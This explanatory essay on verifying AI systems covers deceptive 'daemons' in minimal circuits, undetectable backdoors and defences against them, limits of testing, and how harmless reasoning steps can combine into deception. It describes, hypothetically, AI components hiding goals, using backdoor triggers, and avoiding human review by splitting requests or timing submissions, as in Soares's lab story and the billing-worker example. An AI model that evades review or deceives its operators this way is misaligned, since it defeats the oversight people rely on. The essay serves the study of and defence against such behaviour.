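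These theorems cover the hardest cases, and a particular system may be much easier to check, especially if it was designed to be. The billing company could move the fraud check into a short script that no worker can edit, and prove that no release can bypass the script, whatever goals the workers have.

### Whether the smallest circuit can contain a hidden agent

A developer might also try to leave a component no room for a hidden goal by making it as small as possible. Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem, meaning the one with the fewest logic gates, can contain a goal-directed system, which he called a daemon. Suppose a developer searches for a circuit that has predicted sales well in the past. The search might find one with a daemon that predicts well only so that the search will select it. Under other conditions, the daemon might make false predictions that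 serve its own goal.

Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit would not contain a daemon. If a circuit uses 900 gates to predict and another 100 to work out the answer to "Should I predict well?", a smaller circuit could have "yes" built in and leave out the 100. The smaller circuit would also be unable to decide against predicting well.

The natural way to prove this would be to find a recipe for turning any circuit with a daemon into a smaller one without it. But the daemon's gates may be tangled up with the rest of the circuit, and if the daemon is obfuscated, meaning scrambled so that nobody can work out what its parts do, no efficient recipe exists. One reader correctly objected that the proof requires only that a smaller circuit exist, not that anyone can find it efficiently, but this leaves few obvious ways to construct a proof. Another reader pointed out that a circuit that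 predicts a scheming opponent's moves in a game must contain a model of a schemer. Christiano agreed that any theorem would have to exclude problems that already have an agent built into them.

Hubinger argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that the smallest circuit can behave deceptively. The argument has four steps:

1. For some varied set of tasks, the smallest circuit that does well enough first learns a policy and then follows it. The tasks might be of the form "classify this image using these training examples". With enough of them, a circuit that stored every answer would be larger than one that learns.
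2. On at least one of these tasks, the learning produces a deceptive policy.
3. Combine the N tasks into one big task that presents each of them equally often. A circuit's score on the big task is its average score on the small ones, V*(π) = (1/N) Σ V_T(π), so the smallest circuit that reaches the required score is the same as before.
4. That circuit behaves deceptively on one of the small tasks, so the smallest circuit for the big task can behave deceptively.

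The circuit has no unnecessary gates, but the policy it learns may be larger than necessary, because the smallest circuit that can search for a policy does not necessarily find the smallest one.

Steps 1 and 2 are assumptions, and only steps 3 and 4 are a proof. One reader doubted step 1 because a circuit under pressure to be efficient should contain the answer, not a search for it. Hubinger replied that a general search method seems hard to beat at finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped curve. The reader agreed that no table of answers could cover infinitely many curves, but still expected good direct methods to do better than learning. Another reader noticed that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive", so it would work for any other property. The argument about deception therefore depends entirely on the assumptions. Hubinger also cautioned that the result does not apply directly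 to real machine learning.

Christiano found the argument reasonably convincing. He then asked whether the search for small circuits causes the deception or is incidental to it. Suppose that this search is safe, and that a component it produces trains a second model to forecast revenue. A person who judges the forecast and understands why the search is safe would trust the second model more if the component had also found it by safe search. Training on that person's judgements would then push the component towards using safe search. This works only if safe search produces models about as good as those from other methods. Christiano called it "totally unclear" whether the idea could work at every level, but did not think Hubinger's counterexample was a reason to abandon it. In 2022, researchers were still trying to extend such guarantees to inner searches.

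If one of the billing workers trains a model to spot fraud, evidence about the worker does not automatically cover the model, so the verifier should treat the model as a tenth component.

### Backdoors and defences against them

A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on particular inputs. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can detect certain backdoors. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that even unlimited computing power would not be enough to detect them in some deep networks. Agents that share a secret may also be able to hide signals in ordinary-looking messages, so a verifier cannot rule out every private channel by reading what they write.

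Defence is easier for a monitor that only judges each input as it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a game. An attacker starts with a function f, such as a program that classifies payments as honest or fraudulent. A trigger is picked at random, since defence could be impossible if the attacker chose it. The attacker then replaces f with a function f* that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with f on at most a share ε of all inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to tell which.

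When computing power is unlimited, the defender's success depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions that the attacker can use. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. The defender samples the function's answers on other inputs, uses them to predict its answer on the suspicious input, and takes a majority vote over many such predictions. If the vote disagrees with the function's actual answer, the defender raises an alarm.

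The chance of error is roughly proportional to dε, and Christiano and colleagues' proof bounds it at about 15dε. For d = 1,000 and ε = 10⁻⁶, that bound is 1.5%, but for ε = 10⁻⁴ it exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Although rarer triggers are harder to find in ordinary testing, they are therefore easier to defend against, because f* has to break an otherwise regular pattern in just a few places.

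This method can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast defence exists whenever an algorithm can efficiently learn the class of functions from examples. But they prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no fast defence exists for the class of all circuits of reasonable size, because an attacker can obfuscate such circuits.

Sometimes defence is much faster than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input, and each possible series ends at a "leaf". In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has at most a 1,000 × 2⁻³⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of reaching a leaf at least 30 tests deep. A sufficiently rare backdoor needs a very deep leaf, in either the original tree or the altered one, so the defender can count the tests applied to an input and raise an alarm if there are too many.

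Christiano and colleagues call a defence "mechanistic" if it looks at how the model reached its answer. Looking for rarely used parts will not always work. They describe a formula that has a backdoor on a single input, even though every gate in the formula receives every combination of its inputs at least an eighth of the time.

Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors as an analogy for a model that cooperates in training and stops when it recognises that training is over. The analogy is imperfect because nobody picks that model's trigger at random. Defences that rely on learning are also less reassuring when learning produced the problem. A mechanistic defence might do better if it could find the part of the model that detects whether it is in training. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the cryptographic obfuscation they describe, but they find it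 much more plausible that training could leave a model obfuscated in a looser sense. But a developer has the whole training record, which may contain enough information to find the trigger anyway.

A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this that relies on regularities in the correct answers, whatever the attacker did to the model. The simplest case is a linear function, for which f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r). Instead of giving the model x, the defender picks a random r, asks about x + r and r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. If the arithmetic wraps around like the hours on a clock, x + r and r are each equally likely to be any input. A model that is wrong on one input in 1,000 will then lead to a wrong result at most two times in 1,000, even if x is the trigger.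 Writing billing code has no such structure, so this method would help with few of the team's tasks.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if an attacker can install a trigger rule just by mislabelling training examples, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn the rule by repeating the training. Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on one secret position in a list of 16 numbers, the attacks were 86% to 94% accurate and the defender's reconstructions were 85% to 93% accurate. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, neither the attacks nor the reconstructions did better than chance.

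The defender needs examples of the trigger, which may be hard to get. An existing search tool found good enough examples when the trigger combined up to eight pieces of text, but most attempts failed with ten. The proof also does not cover attackers who write directly into the weights. If the goal was unplanned, the verifier would not know which examples to collect.

### What failure-free tests can show

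A statistical limit applies even if every test is perfect. If a component fails with probability p each time, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 10⁸ trials without a failure, the verifier can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 × 10⁻⁸. That still allows about 30 failures in 10⁹ uses. Reducing this to one would take 3 × 10⁹ trials, which would cost $3 million at a tenth of a cent each.

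Whole-team tests cost far more. If one complete billing job costs $10, a million dollars pays for 100,000 jobs, and even if none failed, the verifier could conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 100,000. That limit also assumes the trials are independent. If the verifier made the 100,000 jobs by changing names and prices in 1,000 basic scenarios, they could provide little more evidence than 1,000 independent trials, which would raise the limit to 3 in 1,000.

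The formula has been proved, but it applies only while the conditions stay the same. Suppose a worker misbehaves only when it reads one particular 64-bit number. The chance that 10⁸ random tests include that number is about 5 in a trillion. The calculated limit would be correct for random inputs, but it would no longer apply once somebody sent the number. Ordinary changes to the team, such as a new model in one role, also make the old trials out of date.

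Christiano gave the example of a model that kills everyone if it receives an edict signed by the pope. The model can recognise the signature, but testers cannot forge it. He argued that any model that fails on some input but never in testing must be able to tell that input from the test inputs. A tester might therefore look inside the model for the part that checks the signature, make it respond as if the signature were valid, and see what the model does. The tester would not need to forge the signature but would have to find the right part first, and audits of internals still miss many planted objectives.

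### Harmless steps that combine into deception

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group, argued that inspecting a system's thoughts for deception could fail even if the inspection worked well, because deceptiveness is not a property of particular thoughts. If deceiving its operators would help a system reach its goals, that is a fact about the world, and a system that is good at finding useful facts may discover it through reasoning that nobody is monitoring.

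He illustrated this with an AI system that sends experiments to a laboratory run by people. Its developers have trained it to stop any thought that leads towards deception. The story runs as follows:

1. The system notices that long lists of instructions cause delays. The cause is that people review them, but it cannot think about this, because such thoughts might lead to deception.
2. Its reasoning about the delays keeps stalling, so a part of the system that monitors progress tries a standard technique and restates the problem in abstract form. The operators become points in a network, with numbers for how carefully each one checks.
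3. A general search method, which the system also uses for strategy games, finds the best route through the network. The answer is to send a dozen small requests first and the long list on a particular weekday.
4. The system translates the answer back and has a plan for avoiding review.

Restating a problem and searching a network are useful skills, so developers could not train the system to avoid them without making it much less capable. Good behaviour in an early version would also not be strong evidence that a later version, with more ways to combine its skills, would behave well.

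Soares called the story unlikely in its details and offered no experiment, so the argument is a conjecture. He thought developers could avoid the problem by ensuring that deception would not actually help the system with any of its goals, or by ensuring that the system never combines its skills in this way. He thought the second option would take a much deeper understanding of the system's thinking than people expected.

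Mark Xu, a co-author of the work on backdoor defence, replied that most people who want honest AI plan to train it to report its own thinking, not just to punish deceptive thoughts. He also asked why the system would use something as elaborate as an abstract network when there might be simpler ways around the training. Soares accepted that this was a fair question, but said he had met researchers at major companies who thought punishing deception might be enough. He also doubted that training a system to report its thinking would solve the problem, because a system can understand its own thinking without caring about reporting it.

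In a decomposed system, the steps could be spread over several components. One billing worker might record that large releases wait two days for human approval. A second could treat the delay as a scheduling problem, and a third could find that splitting each release into small pieces gets it out fastest. A monitor that read any one of the workers' tickets would see only routine planning.

The verifier could still test the plan by having the company make human approval of large releases instant but just as thorough. A team that wanted only speed would then have no reason to split them. A team that kept splitting them might be avoiding review, or it might be repeating a habit. To find out which, the verifier could have people review the small releases just as closely and see whether the team looks for another way around review.
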